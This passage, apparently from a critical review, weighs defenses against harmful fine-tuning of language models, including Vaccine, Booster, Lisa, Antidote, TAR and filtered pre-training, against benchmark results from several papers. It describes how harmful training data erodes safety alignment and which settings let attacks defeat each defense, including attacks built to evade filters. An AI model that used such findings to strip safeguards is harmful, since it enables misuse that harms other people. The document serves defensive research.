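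None of these models is safe by ordinary standards, partly because their initial safety training was weak, as it was in the *Vaccine* experiments. SFT scored 52.3% even when the customer's data was harmless. Harmful data raised that score by about 27 points, and Antidote removed a little over half of the increase. Adding the other defenses to Antidote helped only slightly. Averaged over three harmful ratios, Antidote scored 63.4% alone, 61.0% with Vaccine, 61.2% with Lisa and 62.7% with both.

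### Whether harmful behavior sits in particular weights

Antidote assumes that a fairly small set of weights produces the harmful answers, and that the customer's task mostly depends on other weights. Huang and colleagues offer some support for this by showing that pruning brought the model's representations of the alignment data closer to those of the original aligned model, which they interpret as the model recovering its safety training.

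In another experiment, however, Huang and colleagues scored the weights using harmless data instead of harmful data and pruned as before. If Antidote worked by finding harmful weights, this should have made it much less effective, but the average harmful score rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%, and each score in that test has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The harmful dataset therefore seems to matter little, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it is necessary. Pruning the largest weights without using any data gave a harmful score of 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples. Most of the benefit may come from deleting large or heavily used weights of any kind, which disturbs whatever the model learned last.

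Panacea, a later defense that Huang helped develop, fits that reading. Wang and colleagues found that adding random changes to a fine-tuned model's weights could make it safer, but also made it somewhat worse at the customer's task. Panacea therefore computes the changes instead of choosing them at random, to restore safety while keeping the model's accuracy.

Repairing a model may not require locating harmful parameters. *Safety at One Shot*, a 2026 paper, reports that a few epochs of training on a single safety example fully restored alignment, regardless of how many harmful examples the earlier fine-tuning had used. If that holds generally, harmful fine-tuning leaves most of a model's safety training in place and only stops it from taking effect.

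## How well the defenses hold up: Huang's survey and outside tests

Most of the scores so far come from experiments that Huang ran or helped run. His survey places them alongside other work in the field, and since 2025 other researchers have tested some of his methods.

Huang and colleagues first posted the survey in September 2024, and the current version includes work from February 2026. Huang began by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "harmful fine-tuning" and "tampering attack", and chose 14 early papers as seeds. He then looked for newer papers that cited the seeds and checked reference lists for papers he had missed. He alone collects and categorizes the papers, and his co-authors correct mistakes in a public list. This method is a quick way to follow a young field, but it relies on one person's judgment, while a formal systematic review normally has two people screen papers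 independently. It also favors work connected to the seeds, which include Vaccine and Lisa.

### Why the survey does not rank defenses

The survey lists nearly 40 defenses in tables but doesn't rank them by effectiveness. Some researchers tested only against harmful data, and others only against harmless data that still weakens alignment. Even tests of the same kind used different datasets. The starting models differ too. Huang usually aligns a model himself, because a developer's own safety training might include unknown steps that make a defense look better than it is. Many other groups start from a model its developer has already aligned.

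Huang and colleagues reason from how the defenses work rather than ranking them. A defense that simulates harmful data during alignment, as Booster does, should help most against harmful data. Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model, or repairing the model afterwards, should help whatever the data contains. Nobody has tested these predictions properly. According to the survey's table, the original papers tested nearly every defense, including all four of Huang's, against only the basic form of attack. Later attacks are designed to evade filters, as Huang's own Virus is, or to make harmless data more damaging.

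### Two goals and some open questions

The survey describes two ways a defense could fully succeed. In one, the model learns the harmful examples in the customer's data but still refuses every other harmful request. In the other, which Huang's "fantasy curve" illustrates, the model can't learn the harmful examples at all.

Huang and colleagues know of no successful attempt to let a model learn harmful examples without generalizing from them. Such a defense would be valuable because one that makes a model hard to train may also make it hard to train on the customer's own task. Building it is difficult because models generalize so readily from harmful training.

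Several of the survey's open questions concern Huang's own methods:

- Researchers don't know whether every harmful fine-tuning attack causes embedding drift. If some attacks work without it, Vaccine prepares the model for the wrong problem in those cases.
- Nobody has worked out when the terms that RepNoise, TAR and Booster use against harmful learning will make a model forget ordinary knowledge too.
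- T-Vaccine, Antidote and several other defenses assume that only some layers or weights matter for safety. The survey calls the connection between them "strong but mysterious" and asks for a study to explain it.

In an appendix of personal opinions, Huang and colleagues also advise researchers to test on reinforcement learning from human feedback if they can, then on fine-tuning of all the weights, and on LoRA last, though they recognize that the better options require more resources. The experiments on Huang's four defenses all used LoRA, so it matters how the defenses perform when training can change every weight.

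### Tests by authors of rival methods

In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced a competing defense called Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS). It trains the model on alignment data and customer data together and gives each customer example a weight, which falls when the model's loss on that example is above average. Harmful examples conflict with the safe answers in the alignment data, so they tend to have a high loss and soon have very little effect on training.

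On the film reviews, with 0% to 20% harmful data, the average harmful score was 1.3% with BDS, 10.9% with Booster, 21.9% with Lisa, 28.2% with Vaccine and 33.6% with SFT. Hu and colleagues seem to have reused the older methods' scores from the Booster paper, since they match to the last digit, so this probably isn't outside confirmation of Huang's results. One of the team, Li Shen, also co-wrote T-Vaccine and CTRAP with Huang.

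Their tests of Booster on uploads with a larger share of harmful data are new. Booster's harmful score was 40.6% when 30% of the data was harmful, 68.4% at 40% and 77.2% at 50%, and it stayed at about that level up to 100%. SFT reached 75.3% in Huang's largest test, so Booster probably gives no protection once half the upload is harmful. BDS stayed below 2% throughout, but it is a fine-tuning-stage defense and so has the advantage of access to the customer's data. A filter should also catch most of the harmful data in an upload that is half harmful.

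*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) reports new experiments on Vaccine and Booster. It introduces PATCHER, a rival alignment-stage defense that simulates hundreds of harmful training steps, where Booster simulates one. The researchers used each method to align Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and then fine-tuned all its weights on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. For three sets of test questions, the table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated fully harmful, averaged over five runs.

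| Method | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Of Huang's two defenses, Vaccine did clearly worse than SFT, and Booster did about the same or slightly worse. When the researchers took the harmful examples from two other datasets, Vaccine never beat SFT, and Booster never beat it by more than about three points. Booster had helped much more in Huang's LoRA tests on film reviews, where it scored 25.5% and SFT scored 61.7% with the same number of examples and the same 20% harmful ratio.

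Full fine-tuning seems the most likely cause, but this experiment can't confirm that because the model and the task had changed too. Booster is also sensitive to its settings, and researchers proposing a competing method have less reason to search for good ones. Vaccine's result may reflect a poor alignment run, since Vaccine also did worse than SFT against prompts written to get around a model's refusals, an attack that involves no fine-tuning.

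The alignment times are closer to Huang's, at least for Booster. Alignment with Booster took 3.3 times as long as with SFT, compared with 3.4 times in his test. Vaccine took only a third longer than SFT, although Huang had found that it roughly doubled the time.

### TamperBench

The survey calls for a standard benchmark and lists *TamperBench*, which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built for open-weight models, as an early attempt. They reimplemented seven alignment-stage defenses, including Booster and T-Vaccine. Some of the team had developed other defenses in the comparison, but those did little better.

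For each model and type of attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings. They kept the most damaging combination that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. They rated the answers from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to harmful answers that were specific and convincing.

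Without a defense, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Booster changed the average by no more than 0.04 on that model and on Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine lowered the average somewhat on the Llama models, though never below 0.70, but it seriously damaged those models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to less than 0.1 before any attack.

Huang's experiments would not have revealed that damage, because fine-tune accuracy measures only performance on the customer's task after training. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that T-Vaccine may not have been designed to preserve general ability before fine-tuning. Booster did less damage, lowering Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 with better ones. Customers would notice this loss if they wanted a general assistant rather than a tool for sorting film reviews.

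Booster did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings for this attack, it cut the harm rating from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the rating was at least 0.82 whatever the settings.

Neither version of the attack closely matches a fine-tuning service. The strong attack is too severe because a customer can't choose among 40 combinations of training settings. The weak attack has a small share of harmful data, like a careless customer's upload, but it runs for only 64 steps, far fewer than Huang's own training runs. The result on Qwen3-8B is still the best outside evidence that Booster's approach can work, and the result on Llama shows how much its success depends on the model.

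These three papers barely test Huang's other two defenses, Lisa and Antidote. Lisa appears only in the scores that Hu and colleagues seem to have reused, and none of the three tests Antidote. The Antidote discussed in the June 2026 paper is a different method by Sanyal and colleagues.

### The dispute over durability

RepNoise and TAR, two defenses by other groups, use harmful data during alignment, as Booster does. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into random noise. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues had already retested both defenses and found that they could become much less effective when the test setup changed. They advised developers to limit their claims to avoid misleading readers.

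Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had reported part of the problem themselves. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), they tested each of their defended models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. TAR's resistance varied when the attack used parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, or some learning rates that were not used in TAR's training.

Huang and colleagues write that the claims of Qi, Wei and colleagues "have become very controversial", but don't explain the objections. Elsewhere in the survey, they cite both that paper and Antidote as evidence that early defenses are sensitive to fine-tuning settings. They therefore seem to accept the paper's main finding, if not necessarily its scope. In the Booster paper, Huang describes the failures as "corner attack cases" and argues that research on alignment-stage defenses is "still necessary".

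Whether a corner case matters depends on who controls the training. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep trying settings until one defeats the defense. A fine-tuning service can limit training to settings it has tested, so these failures of RepNoise and TAR don't show that Vaccine or Booster would fail on such a service.

The broader criticism does apply to Huang's methods. Customers still choose the task, the amount of data and, if they are hostile, the share of it that is harmful. Booster weakens when any of these changes, and Antidote's tests showed that a provider can't always use the settings that suit a defense. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Papers often report that these defenses resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but in outside tests the best last only several hundred.

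### Why Huang is pessimistic about open-weight models

When a company releases a model's weights, it controls only the safety training. It can't filter the user's data, run Lisa during fine-tuning or apply Antidote afterwards. Huang and colleagues say they are pessimistic about defense here because the user can simply train for longer and the pre-trained model has already absorbed harmful material. They also describe an extreme case that no defense could prevent, in which a user takes a model that is already unsafe and falsely claims to have made it from the company's release.

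They also question why a company should worry. If users train and run a model themselves, the company isn't clearly responsible for its answers. The survey suggests an attacker might want to embarrass the company, but it omits a simpler motive, getting help with something dangerous. The harm would then fall on other people, whoever was legally responsible. Hossain and colleagues consider this risk increasingly urgent because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

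The evidence supports Huang's pessimism about the technical problem more strongly than it supports his doubts about whether the problem matters. In the main *TamperBench* experiment, all 21 models, including five with added defenses, had a worst-case harm rating above 0.74 after an attack that left most of their abilities intact. The TAR defense lowered the worst-case rating by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

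### Deep Ignorance as a test of the pre-training claim

If harmful fine-tuning mostly uncovers what a model learned in pre-training, a model that never learned the material should be much harder to corrupt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about dangerous biology out of a pre-training corpus and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The researchers reported that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing defenses applied after pre-training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

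This is good evidence for part of Huang's claim, because even long fine-tuning did not easily supply specialist knowledge that pre-training had left out. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide further evidence in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Without any fine-tuning, they obtained harmful answers from models defended with TAR and a similar method.

However, the experiment covers only one subject, and it tests a model's knowledge rather than its tendency to give harmful answers, which Huang's harmful score measures. Removing everything that helps a model write a threat or a fraudulent email would be much harder than removing technical biology from a corpus, because such messages draw on ordinary language and knowledge of people. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering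 may therefore protect an open-weight model against some of the most serious misuse, but a provider would still need to train its model to refuse harmful requests and keep fine-tuning from undoing that training.
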